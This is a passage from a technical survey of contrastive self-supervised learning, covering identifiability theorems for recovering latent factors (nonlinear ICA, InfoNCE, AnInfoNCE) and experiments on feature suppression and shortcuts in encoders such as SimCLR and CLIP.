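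For most augmentations, the trained network classified CIFAR-10 images about as well as a much simpler procedure, which reduces each image to its 32 main directions of variation and partially equalises the variance along them (partial whitening). Most of the benefit of training came from this whitening rather than from invariance to the augmentations. The exception was the set of augmentations that practitioners prefer, which combines random crop sizes and shapes, horizontal flips and nonlinear colour changes. With these, the filters became localised patches instead of waves that fill the whole filter, and the embedding captured more than partial whitening. The theory doesn't yet cover these augmentations or the deep networks that practitioners use with them.

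## Proofs and tests of the recovery of latent factors

An embedding can minimise its loss and still have no known relation to the latent factors behind the data, such as the pigment in a cat's fur or the position of a lamp. Proving a relation requires assumptions about how the latent factors produced the data and how they differ between the two members of a positive pair. Such a proof establishes identifiability only up to some ambiguity, which determines which interpretations are safe. If only a rotation remains unknown, distances between embeddings reflect distances between latent factors, but single coordinates have no meaning. If an arbitrary invertible map remains unknown, we can learn little even from the distances.

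### Nonlinear independent component analysis

The proofs grew out of independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent sources from their mixtures, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. In the nonlinear version, an unknown invertible function mixes the sources $s$ into an observation $x$, and the analyst sees only $x$. Without further information, this problem has no unique solution, as *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) recounts.

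Two independent standard Gaussian sources show why. If they are plotted as points in the plane, and each point is rotated about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, the distribution stays the same. The new coordinates are therefore also independent Gaussians, but each mixes both sources, and no amount of data would let us distinguish them from the true sources. The same problem arises with other continuous sources, because each can first be stretched separately to make it Gaussian.

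A second observed quantity can help determine which latent factors produced the data. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) uses time. The method cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to predict which segment a single data point came from. The theory assumes that the sources' distributions differ between segments, for instance because their variances rise and fall. In the simplest case, the log density of source $s_i$ in segment $k$ is $\lambda_i(k)\,q(s_i)$ plus a constant, where $q$ is the same in every segment and $\lambda_i(k)$ changes between segments. For a Gaussian source with a changing variance, $q(s) = -s^2/2$.

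The ideal classifier's log-odds for segment $k$ against segment 1 equal the difference between the log densities of $x$ in the two segments, if the segments are equally long. The mixing function affects both densities in the same way, so it cancels:

$$w_k^{\top}h(x) + b_k = \sum_i \big[\lambda_i(k)-\lambda_i(1)\big]\,q(s_i) + c_k$$

Here $h(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer, $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the classifier's weights for segment $k$, and $c_k$ doesn't depend on $x$. There is one such equation for each segment. With enough segments, and variances that change independently enough of each other, one can solve the equations for every $q(s_i)$ as a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h(x)$. If two variances always changed in proportion, the equations would contain only a fixed combination of their two terms, so one couldn't solve for each term separately.

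Linear ICA, an older method with its own identifiability proof, then removes the remaining linear mixing. For the Gaussian sources, this gives the square of each source. Each source's sign can be recovered in principle, but Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that the procedure in their proof may be very hard to carry out.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner generalised the idea in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018). They replaced time with any observed auxiliary variable $u$, provided that the sources are independent of each other given $u$ and that $u$ changes their distributions enough. The network learns to tell true pairs $(x,u)$ from pairs with a mismatched $u$, which is contrastive learning with negative samples. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) lists a time stamp and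 a second, randomly disturbed view of the same object as possible auxiliary variables. Using a second view brings the theory close to SimCLR, which trains on pairs of altered copies.

### A theorem for InfoNCE on the sphere

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved an identifiability result for InfoNCE itself. They assume the following:

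- An unknown function $g$ turns a vector of latent factors $z$ into an observation $x = g(z)$, and two different vectors never give the same observation.
- The vector $z$ has length 1, and across the data it is spread uniformly over the unit sphere.
- For an anchor with factors $z$, the positive's factors $\tilde z$ follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution centred on $z$.
- The negatives are independent draws from the whole of the data, and their number $M$ goes to infinity.
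- The encoder $f$ and the combined map $h(z) = f(g(z))$ are differentiable, and the encoder is flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss. Its outputs lie on a sphere with as many dimensions as the latent one and with radius $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature and $\kappa$ comes from the von Mises-Fisher distribution.

A von Mises-Fisher distribution is roughly a bell curve wrapped onto a sphere. Its density is

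$$p(\tilde z \mid z) = \frac{e^{\kappa z^{\top}\tilde z}}{C_p}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how tightly the positives cluster around the anchor and $C_p$ makes the total probability 1. With $\kappa = 10$, the density 30° away from the anchor is 26% of its peak, and at a right angle it is about 1/22,000 of the peak. It never reaches zero. It also depends only on the angle from the anchor, so a positive is as likely to differ from its anchor in one latent direction as in any other. For photographs this is a strong assumption, because it means that the augmentations disturb the colour, the lighting and the identity of the object all to the same degree.

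Under these assumptions, any encoder that minimises the loss satisfies

$$f(g(z)) = \sqrt{\tau\kappa}\;A z$$

for some orthogonal matrix $A$, that is, a rotation or a reflection. The encoder has undone the generating process without ever seeing $g$ or $z$.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from Wang and Isola's limit for many negatives, with its alignment and uniformity terms. The uniformity term averages $e^{h(z)^{\top}h(z')/\tau}$ over random inputs $z'$. When the latent factors are uniform on the sphere, this average is the constant that would turn $e^{h(z)^{\top}h(\tilde z)/\tau}$ into a probability density, up to a factor for the sphere's area. The two terms therefore combine into

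$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde z \sim p(\cdot\mid z)}\log q_h(\tilde z \mid z), \qquad q_h(\tilde z\mid z) = \frac{e^{h(z)^{\top}h(\tilde z)/\tau}}{C_h(z)}$$

This is the cross-entropy between the true distribution of positives, $p$, and the distribution $q_h$ that the encoder implies. If the factors were not uniformly distributed, the average would include extra weights and the identity would not hold.

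A cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. A flexible enough encoder can make them equal, and taking logarithms then gives

$$\frac{h(z)^{\top}h(\tilde z)}{\tau} - \log C_h(z) = \kappa\, z^{\top}\tilde z - \log C_p$$

When $\tilde z = z$, the first term on each side equals $\kappa$ because the embedding has squared length $\tau\kappa$, so the two constants must be equal. Cancelling them leaves $h(z)^{\top}h(\tilde z) = \tau\kappa\, z^{\top}\tilde z$ for every pair. Up to scale, the encoder preserves all inner products, and therefore all angles and distances.

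The remaining step is to show that a map that preserves inner products is a rotation or a reflection. Suppose $\tau\kappa = 1$, and let $e_1, e_2, \dots$ be the unit vectors along the latent axes. Their images $h(e_1), h(e_2), \dots$ are also perpendicular and of length 1, so they can serve as a new set of axes. The coordinate of $h(z)$ along $h(e_i)$ is $h(z)^{\top}h(e_i) = z^{\top}e_i$, the original coordinate $z_i$. So $h$ keeps every coordinate and only rotates or reflects the axes.

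The radius matters for encoders that always output vectors of length 1. Zaliaduonis and colleagues show that these encoders can achieve the match only if $\kappa = 1/\tau$, so the temperature has to fit the spread of the positive pairs. They also prove the theorem without requiring the map to be differentiable.

### Why the axes stay unknown

The matrix $A$ could be any rotation or reflection, because none of them changes the loss. If the first two latent factors are an object's hue and its height, an encoder whose first coordinate is 0.6 times the hue plus 0.8 times the height is as good as one whose first coordinate is the hue. A linear probe can still find the direction of hue, but it needs examples labelled with their hue. Linear ICA, the last step of the time-contrastive method, can't determine the rotation here, because points spread uniformly over a sphere have the same distribution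 after any rotation.

Zimmermann and colleagues also prove that individual factors can be recovered under different assumptions. The latent factors must fill a convex region such as a box, the probability of a positive must fall off exponentially with its distance from the anchor, and the loss must use the same distance. If this is an $L^p$ distance with $p \ge 1$, other than the Euclidean distance ($p=2$), the best encoder recovers every factor up to order, sign and scale. The $L^1$ distance, for example, adds up the differences along the separate axes. Rotating the axes changes those sums, so the loss differs between the true axes and rotated ones. Pairs that fit the $L^1$ case arise when most factors barely change between anchor and positive and a few change a lot.

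Latent factors plausibly change sparsely between nearby frames of a video, and Zimmermann and colleagues tested this idea on outlines of pedestrians from street videos. They scored the encoders by the mean correlation coefficient, which matches each embedding coordinate to one factor and averages the correlations. For frames 0.05 seconds apart on average, the encoder trained with a loss that assumed sparse changes scored 77%, compared with 58% for the encoder trained with a loss that assumed Gaussian changes.

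### Tests with known factors

To test the theorems, Zimmermann and colleagues generated data by passing ten latent factors through a random invertible network. They then trained an encoder on the data and measured $R^2$, the share of the variance in the true factors that a linear regression on the embedding explains. With every assumption satisfied, $R^2$ was 0.994, compared with 0.997 for a network trained directly on the true factors and 0.67 for a regression on the raw data. $R^2$ stayed at 0.98 or above when the assumptions were violated with the wrong $\kappa$, differently shaped distributions of positives, or factors that weren't uniform. It fell sharply once the data as a whole were more concentrated than the positives around an anchor, because positives and negatives then look alike.

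A harder test used 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 rendered images of an object under a coloured spotlight. Ten factors set the object's position, rotation and colour, the colour of the ground, and the position and colour of the light. When the loss matched how the pairs were generated and the embeddings were confined to a box, as the factors were, a linear fit from embeddings to factors had an $R^2$ of 0.97. The mean correlation coefficient between individual coordinates and factors was 98%. Without the box, $R^2$ was still 0.96, but the mean correlation fell to 55%. A linear map could therefore recover the factors from either encoder's embeddings, but only the first encoder's coordinates each matched a single factor.

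However, the experimenters could build these pairs only because they already knew the factors behind each image. They drew each positive's factors near the anchor's and looked up the image that matched best. The choices that practitioners usually make gave much weaker results. With embeddings of length 1, $R^2$ fell to 0.66, since the factors fill a box, which doesn't fit onto a sphere. With SimCLR's augmentations in place of the chosen pairs, it fell to 0.46. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the second drop to the mismatch between the pairs that augmentations produce and those the loss assumes. The theorem shows that recovery is possible, but training with standard augmentations recovered less than half of the variance in the factors, on images far simpler than photographs.

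### Content and style

Augmentations typically leave some factors unchanged. For example, a cat is still a cat after a crop or a colour change. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) modelled this in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* by splitting the latent factors into content $c$, which is identical in both members of every positive pair, and style $s$, a random subset of which changes in each pair. Only a subset changes because a single augmentation rarely affects every style factor. A colour distortion doesn't change an object's position, for instance, and a horizontal flip doesn't change its colours.

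Contrastive training can be proved to identify the content, which both members of a pair share, as a block. This means that the embedding depends only on the content and that an invertible map recovers the content from it. Alignment requires both members of every pair to have the same embedding, so the embedding can't depend on style, which changes between them. Uniformity requires the embeddings to spread out, so the encoder must keep all the content, because merging inputs with different content would leave some of the space unused.

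The guarantee rests on more realistic assumptions than that of Zimmermann and colleagues, but it is weaker. It doesn't require independent factors, and it even allows content to influence style, as a cat's breed influences the colour of its coat. However, the invertible map may distort the content in any smooth way, so a linear probe for a content factor might fail even though the factor is fully present, and the distance between two embeddings need not reflect how much their contents differ. "Content" means whatever the pairing rule leaves unchanged, which can include things a person would find unimportant, such as the tint of the lamp if the crops keep their colours.

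### Pairs that vary some factors more than others

Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, argue that real augmentations fit neither model, because they disturb every factor to some degree and some far more than others. A tight crop can change an object's apparent position drastically, while a blur only softens its edges. They describe the positives by

$$p(z^{+}\mid z) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \Lambda_i\,(z_i^{+}-z_i)^2\Big)$$

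where a large $\Lambda_i$ means that factor $i$ hardly changes between anchor and positive, and a small one means that it changes a lot. Equal values give back the von Mises-Fisher distribution. Very large values for some factors and small values for the others approximate content and style.

Their loss, AnInfoNCE, replaces the cosine with a weighted squared distance that has the same form, and it learns the weights during training. They prove that its minimiser recovers the factors up to an orthogonal map that mixes only factors with equal $\Lambda_i$. If every factor has a different $\Lambda_i$, the encoder therefore recovers each one separately, up to its sign. Unequal disturbance breaks the original theorem, but it helps once the loss allows for it, because it gives the latent space preferred axes.

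In simulations with ten factors, five of which varied more than the others, AnInfoNCE recovered all ten. Ordinary InfoNCE recovered only the five that varied less, and $R^2$ for the rest was near zero. When Rusak and colleagues generated images of handwritten digits from ten factors with concentrations spread between 5 and 50, $R^2$ was 0.997 for AnInfoNCE and 0.774 for InfoNCE.

Nobody knows the true latent factors of photographs, so the experiments on them tested whether a linear classifier could tell from an image's embedding which augmentations the image had undergone, where guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE raised the average accuracy on augmentations from 57.7% to 80.5%, but accuracy on object classes fell from 90.9% to 88.4%. On ImageNet, accuracy on augmentations rose from 74.4% to 79.3%, while accuracy on object classes fell from 68.2% to 59.0%. An embedding that retains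 more of the latent factors can therefore be worse at classifying objects, which is how people usually judge embeddings.

To find the cause, they returned to the digits and changed only the source of the pairs. The loss of accuracy disappeared when the pairs came from the known factors and returned when they came from SimCLR's augmentations. In the latent space, augmented copies of one digit didn't form a single bell-shaped cloud around the original and sometimes formed two separate clumps, a case that no current theorem covers. In a rendered dataset similar to 3DIdent, AnInfoNCE didn't lose accuracy with any single augmentation, but it did with several combined, which good classification of photographs requires.

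The results on rendered images also differed from the theorem's prediction in the favourable case, where pairs were drawn from the true factors. A nonlinear regression on the AnInfoNCE embedding reached an $R^2$ of 0.94, but a linear one reached only 0.38. The relation would be linear under the theorem's conditions, so either the data or the training must not have met them.

### Extension to supervised classification

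The argument from time-contrastive learning also applies to networks trained on labels, with classes in place of segments. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each class $c$ has a direction $v_c$ on the latent sphere and that the factors of its members follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution around $v_c$ with concentration $\kappa$. If the classes are equally common, the true log-odds between classes $c$ and $c'$ are $\kappa(v_c - v_{c'})^{\top}z$. A classifier with a linear last layer computes log-odds of the form $\beta(w_c - w_{c'})^{\top}f(x)$, where $w_c$ is the weight vector for class $c$ and $\beta$ is a learned scale. At the minimum of the usual cross-entropy loss, the two expressions are equal for every pair of classes. If the classes point in enough different directions, $f(x)$ must then be a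 linear function of $z$.

This result is compatible with the one for SupCon, where the best embedding sends every image of a class to a single point, because the two rest on different assumptions about the labels. In the SupCon result, each image can belong to only one class. Here the classes overlap, so an image at any point on the latent sphere has some probability of belonging to each class, and its position can be recovered from those probabilities. If the labels were unambiguous, the true log-odds would be infinite and the equations would not determine an image's position within its class.

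In simulations with 5 factors and 100 classes, Reizinger and colleagues measured an $R^2$ of 0.998. It fell to 0.82 with 20 factors, and to about 0.66 when the classes were five times as concentrated, a setting closer to clear-cut labels. On rendered images, networks trained only to classify objects by category also encoded factors that were not in the labels. In one dataset, linear predictions of an object's size had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size when made from the embedding, and 0.21 when made from the pixels. On ImageNet photographs, linear classifiers did better than chance at predicting most of the properties that human annotators had marked. Some of these, such as whether a picture was darker than usual, were just as easy to predict from the pixels or from an untrained network, so they are weak evidence that training had any effect.

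(All these theorems compare an embedding with the true factors. Whether two trained encoders agree with each other is a separate matter, since they could agree and both be wrong about the factors.)

### The diversity condition

Zaliaduonis and colleagues ask how much of the latent space the positives have to reach for the rotation guarantee to hold. Their diversity condition requires that, for almost every anchor, any region of the latent space that contains part of the data has a nonzero chance of containing the positive. In symbols, for almost every $z$ and every region $S$,

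$$P(\tilde z \in S \mid z) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(z \in S) = 0$$

The condition is that every point on the sphere has some chance, however small, of being a positive for a given anchor. A von Mises-Fisher distribution satisfies this because its density is above zero everywhere. A pairing rule that holds even one factor fixed violates it, because an anchor's positives then all lie on a thin slice of the sphere.

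A small example shows how such a rule rewards distortion. Suppose the latent space is the ordinary sphere in three dimensions and the pairing rule never changes the first coordinate. Let the anchor be $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and its positive $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. An encoder that recovers the factors perfectly gives them a similarity of $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. A second encoder multiplies the last two coordinates by 0.9, which gives $(0.6, 0.72, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0, 0.72)$, and then rescales both vectors to length 1. Their squared length before rescaling is $0.36 + 0.5184 = 0.8784$, so their similarity becomes $0.36/0.8784$, or about 0.41. The second encoder aligns the pair better because it gives more weight to the coordinate that the two always share.

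The distortion also makes the embeddings less uniform, which raises the other term of the loss. The proof shows that for a slight distortion this increase is smaller than the gain in alignment. If $\lambda$ is the shrinking factor, the gain in alignment is proportional to $1-\lambda$. The uniformity term rises only with the square of $1-\lambda$, because the even spread is symmetric in every direction and the first-order change is therefore zero. Shrinking by 1% thus improves alignment by an amount on the order of 0.01 and raises the uniformity term by an amount on the order of 0.0001. For $\lambda$ close enough to 1, the distorted map has a strictly lower loss than every rotation and reflection.

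The theorem concerns the lowest values of the loss with infinitely many negatives. It doesn't describe the course of training or identify the best encoder, and it covers only violations of the diversity condition in which some coordinates stay exactly fixed. Diversity also isn't sufficient for recovery. In simulations by Rusak and colleagues, positives could reach every part of the sphere, so the condition held, but InfoNCE still lost the factors that varied most. The rotation theorem also requires the positives to have the right distribution.

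### What happens when one factor stays fixed

Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested their theory on the three-dimensional sphere with five generating processes. The first left the points unchanged, and the second mapped them linearly into seven dimensions. The third twisted the sphere in a spiral about its vertical axis, the fourth rotated patches of it separately, and the fifth was a random invertible network. The encoder was a generic network whose design used no information about the generating process. To violate the condition, they held the first latent coordinate fixed in every positive pair. The table gives the average $R^2$ over five runs.

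| Generating process | Condition holds | Condition fails | Fails, changed loss | Fails, suited encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged points | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | not available |
| Patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

With the condition satisfied, $R^2$ was at least 0.99 for all five processes. With one coordinate fixed, it fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of them. The spiral averaged 0.72, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The first row is the most striking because the data there were the latent factors themselves. The encoder only had to copy its input, but it learned a different mapping.

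Violating the condition also distorted distances. When the condition held, the cosine between two embeddings differed from the true cosine by 0.03 or less on average. When it failed, the average error was about 0.3 for the same four processes. Even in the successful runs, the mean correlation coefficient was only 0.78 to 0.86, as expected if training recovers the space but not its axes.

In a ten-dimensional latent space, fixing one coordinate reduced $R^2$ from 0.97 to 0.02 for a linear generating process. Fixing more coordinates raised it again, to 0.30 with nine fixed. The content and style theorem helps explain this pattern. It guarantees that the encoder keeps whatever the pairs share, which is little when only one coordinate is fixed. The theorem also allows the encoder to keep that coordinate in a curved form, which a linear regression would largely miss, so a score near zero doesn't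 prove that the coordinate is gone. All the measures that Zaliaduonis and colleagues report depend on linear agreement or angles, so they can't show whether the encoder kept it.

The changed loss draws its negatives from the anchor's own slice of the sphere instead of all the data. Rotations and reflections then reach the minimum again, but so do other maps, such as an encoder that turns each slice by a different angle about the axis of the fixed coordinate. The loss compares points only within a slice, and this twist preserves the angles between them, so the loss stays the same. This fits the partial repair in the table, where $R^2$ reached 0.60 to 0.65. For the spiral, the changed loss did no better on average than the original.

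Mixing the two kinds of negatives sometimes worked better than using either alone. With 30% of the negatives from the anchor's slice, the patches reached 0.82. In practice, nobody knows which slice a photograph belongs to. Extra augmented copies of the anchor can replace negatives from its slice, but they use a lot of memory. Zaliaduonis and colleagues regard the changed loss more as a theoretical diagnostic than as a replacement for InfoNCE.

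An encoder suited to the generating process helped far more. For each process except the random network, the experimenters built an encoder whose structure mirrored the inverse of the process, with parameters still to learn. Trained with the ordinary loss and the first coordinate fixed, these encoders reached an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 1.00, but at a higher loss than the generic network. For the unchanged points, the suited encoder ended at a loss of 6.06 and the generic one at 5.71, although only the suited encoder had recovered the factors. A lower contrastive loss therefore doesn't indicate better recovery. The suited encoders succeeded because their architecture ruled out most of the distortions that would have lowered the loss. But the experimenters could design them only because they knew the generating process, which is unknown for photographs.

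To see whether the same pattern appears in photographs, they used SimCLR to train three encoders of about 11 million parameters each on CIFAR-10. The encoders were a convolutional network, which has the local structure of images built in; a vision transformer, which has less of it built in; and a plain network that treats an image as a flat list of numbers. They trained each encoder under three sets of augmentations: all the usual ones, cropping alone, and everything except cropping. Under every set, linear probes for the object class did best on the convolutional network and worst on the plain one. All three encoders did best with the full set, though cropping alone was nearly as good for the plain network. Without cropping, the convolutional network's lead over the plain one grew substantially.

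This agrees with the theory but tests it only indirectly, as Zaliaduonis and colleagues acknowledge. CIFAR-10 doesn't record the true factors, so the probes could measure only how well the embedding separates ten classes, not whether it matches a latent space. Rusak and colleagues found that one of these can improve while the other gets worse. The three sets of augmentations also differ in many ways besides diversity, and strictly speaking all of them violate the condition, because none ever changes the object's class. Convolutional networks may just be better at classifying images, especially when the augmentations help little, whether or not they come closer to inverting the process that produced the images.

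## Controlled experiments on which features are kept

Training can also leave a feature out of the embedding entirely, even when the feature is obvious in the data and useful to people. InfoNCE rewards an encoder for representing a feature only if the feature matches within positive pairs and differs between the anchor and at least some negatives, so it doesn't reward features that the pairing rule scrambles within pairs. Even a feature that would help can disappear if the encoder can identify the positive without it. This is called feature suppression, and an easy feature that takes the place of others is called a shortcut. To study suppression, researchers add competing features to the training data and use linear probes to measure which ones the embedding keeps.

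### Different features, same loss

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that the loss alone doesn't determine which features an encoder keeps. Suppose that every image has several independent features, such as colour and shape, that all of them remain recoverable after augmentation, and that each is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding's. An encoder that outputs only the colour gives both members of every positive pair the same embedding and spreads the embeddings evenly, so by Wang and Isola's result it minimises InfoNCE in the limit of many negatives. An encoder that outputs only the shape also minimises it, although neither embedding contains any information about the feature that the other represents.

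The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, under which the encoder keeps all the content that a pair shares, does not cover this case. It assumes a smooth encoder whose embedding has exactly as many dimensions as the content, while here the embedding has room for only one feature. Nobody knows how many dimensions the content of photographs has, so the theorem may not apply to them either.

### Digits over photographs, and random bits

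Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, copied a handwritten digit onto nine fixed places in each ImageNet photograph before applying SimCLR's augmentations, so both members of a pair showed the same digit. They varied how many different digit images they used. With only a few, many photographs share a digit, so it does little to identify the partner. As the number grew, probes on the embedding got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the photographed objects. A network trained on the ImageNet labels recognised the objects about equally well throughout, so the digits hadn't made the objects unrecognisable.

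Another experiment added channels of random bits to each image, alongside its red, green and blue channels. The augmentations left these bits unchanged, so both images in a pair had the same ones. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size did not prevent this.

So few bits are enough because 15 bits can encode 32,768 different numbers. In a batch of 1,024 images, about 97% of anchors then have a number that no other image shares, and the encoder can find their partners without using the picture. With 5 bits, about 32 other images share each anchor's number, so the picture still helps. Larger batches are a poor remedy, because each extra bit doubles the batch size needed to keep the same number of images sharing an anchor's number. Chen, Luo and Li estimate that 30 bits would require a batch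 of more than a billion. The same bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder, a network that has to reconstruct its whole input and so can't ignore the picture.

Their clearest figures come from images of two digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear probes for the fixed-size digit.

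| Width of the other digit (pixels) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 74.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

At temperature 0.2, the embedding kept almost no information about the small digit once the other was three times as wide, while probes for the large digit stayed above 97% accuracy throughout. A likely reason is that random crops more often show a recognisable part of the large digit in both members of a pair. Crowding isn't the cause, since SimCLR still reached about 99% after training on canvases with eight digits of equal size. The network trained on labels shows that someone who had only the SimCLR embedding might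 wrongly conclude that these images contain one digit each.

### Harder negatives exchange one feature for another

To test what determines which features an encoder keeps, Robinson and colleagues used Trifeature, a set of 100,000 artificial images in which colour, shape and texture each take one of ten values. They trained SimCLR encoders on it without the usual colour augmentation and varied how hard it was to tell the positive from the negatives, making it harder by lowering the temperature or sampling similar negatives more often.

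Training with easy comparisons produced an embedding that represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Harder comparisons improved shape and texture but made colour worse. Linear probes could read colour well from an untrained encoder, so it was the easiest feature before training. Colour may therefore dominate an embedding only because it was easy to use, even if the images differ in more important ways.

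The pattern was the same when they laid digits over photographs from STL-10, a collection of object images. Harder comparisons favoured the objects over the digits. At the easiest settings, probes recognised the objects less accurately after training than before.

Robinson and colleagues also proved that if the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share the same value of a feature, every encoder that minimises the limiting loss suppresses it, because the feature can't be used to distinguish the positive from the negatives. This helps explain the exchange. Hard negatives are images that resemble the anchor in the features the encoder already uses, so concentrating on them makes those features less useful for finding the positive and others more useful.

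To avoid the trade-off, they proposed implicit feature modification. It computes the loss a second time with the positive's similarity lowered by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and every negative's similarity raised by $\varepsilon$, and averages the two losses. In the earlier example with similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2 at temperature 0.5, setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ changes the similarities to 0.8, 0.2 and −0.1, so the second loss is 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the first. The features that the encoder already uses separate the positive from the negatives less well after this change, so representing another feature can reduce the loss by more.

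With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, probe accuracy rose for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real images were smaller. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to at most 81.1%, and on lung scans the $R^2$ for one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615.

### Which of the equally good encoders training finds

Encoders that keep different features can have the same loss, so something other than the loss must determine which features are kept. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue that simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simpler solutions, selects the features. They analysed a linear encoder with the spectral contrastive loss of HaoChen and colleagues. In their model, every image has a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one of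 several kinds of background feature (such as grass or forest), and noise. The class feature has strength $\phi_1$, the subclass feature $\phi_2$, and the background features $\phi_3,\dots,\phi_K$. An embedding with $p \le K$ dimensions is too small to represent all these features.

They proved that, even then, some encoders that minimise the loss on the training set keep the class feature. But the minimiser with the smallest weights, their measure of simplicity, keeps only what corresponds to the $p$ largest numbers in this list:

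$$1,\quad \phi_1^2,\quad \phi_2^2,\quad \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\ \dots,\ \frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}$$

The 1 stands for a constant coordinate, like the one in the two-input example for the spectral loss. The other numbers are the variances of the features, which measure how well each feature distinguishes images. The division by $K-2$ arises because each image has only one of the $K-2$ background features.

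Suppose there are four features and four dimensions, with $\phi_1 = 0.8$, $\phi_2 = 1$ and $\phi_3 = 1.2$. The first four numbers are then 1, 0.64, 1 and 0.72. If $\phi_4 = 1.1$, the fifth is 0.605, and the embedding drops that background feature. If $\phi_4 = 1.2$, the fifth is 0.72, and the embedding instead drops the difference between dogs and cats, even though nothing about the dogs or cats has changed.

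In simulations with a linear encoder trained by gradient descent, the class feature faded when a background feature's variance exceeded its own, as the theorem predicts. The claim that training tends to find the simplest minimiser is still a conjecture for deep networks. Xue and colleagues tested the practical implication, that larger embeddings should reduce feature suppression, on CIFAR-100 images with one added random bit. When they increased the network's width from 4 to 128, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 57.4% on broad classes and from 11.7% to 38.5% on subclasses. Wider networks are also more capable in general, so some of the gain may not come from reduced suppression.

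A larger embedding doesn't always prevent features from being suppressed. Xue and colleagues proved that if every image has its own background, and the augmentations disturb the class but not the background, the simplest minimiser loses the class feature at any embedding size. This fits their experiments on handwritten digits, in which a larger embedding reduced the suppression caused by a few random bits but not the suppression caused by 15.

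Adding a supervised contrastive loss helped, raising accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4% in one test on digits with random bits. Used alone, the supervised loss risks class collapse, and the features it kept also depended on when training stopped. A network trained on the broad classes of CIFAR-100 got better at separating subclasses for about 200 epochs and then got worse.

### Colour and the choice of augmentations

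Designers control which features an embedding keeps mainly through their choice of augmentations. SimCLR learns poorer embeddings when cropping is the only augmentation, which Chen, Luo and Li attribute to colour suppressing object class. SimCLR's colour distortion weakens this shortcut by making colour a less reliable cue for matching two views of the same image. This suits ImageNet, where changing a car's colour doesn't change its class.

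Randomizing hue doesn't suit every task. Suppose a botanist wants to distinguish two flower species that differ only in petal colour, one red and the other yellow. If the augmentation replaces every flower's hue with a random one, a red flower and a yellow flower of the same shape have the same possible partners with the same probabilities. The ratio $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$ is then the same for both, and an ideal encoder gives them the same embedding. A linear probe for the species would do no better than guessing. With crops alone, colour might instead dominate the embedding, and the botanist might overrate its importance for telling other species apart.

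SimCLR's actual distortion removes less than this, partly because practitioners keep the layer before the projection head. The degree of change within pairs also matters for the recovery theorems. The diversity condition of Zaliaduonis and colleagues requires every factor to vary between anchor and positive, but a factor can vary and still be kept. If the hue changes only a little, the members of a pair are still closer in hue than two random images are, so hue still helps to find the partner. Hue becomes useless only when it is completely randomised, but a large change short of that can make a factor too weak a cue to survive, as happened in the simulations by Rusak and colleagues.

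### Images and sounds paired with text

When the pairs consist of images and captions, the loss rewards an image encoder only for what the two sides share. If the training captions are unrelated to the camera's angle, knowing the angle doesn't help to choose the right caption. But a detail can be missing from the embedding even if captions do mention it. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph with two captions. Both mention a couple of boats and a car, but only one says the car is red, and only the other says it is on a street. An ideal image embedding would contain both details, because each makes one of the captions more likely. In practice, the boats and the car are usually enough to pick out either caption from a batch.

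They tested this tendency by adding matching but meaningless identifiers to the images and captions of two standard datasets with five captions per image. They fine-tuned CLIP on these data and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models came to rely mainly on the identifiers and represented the scenes less well. Implicit feature modification and an added reconstruction task each reduced the problem, but neither solved it.

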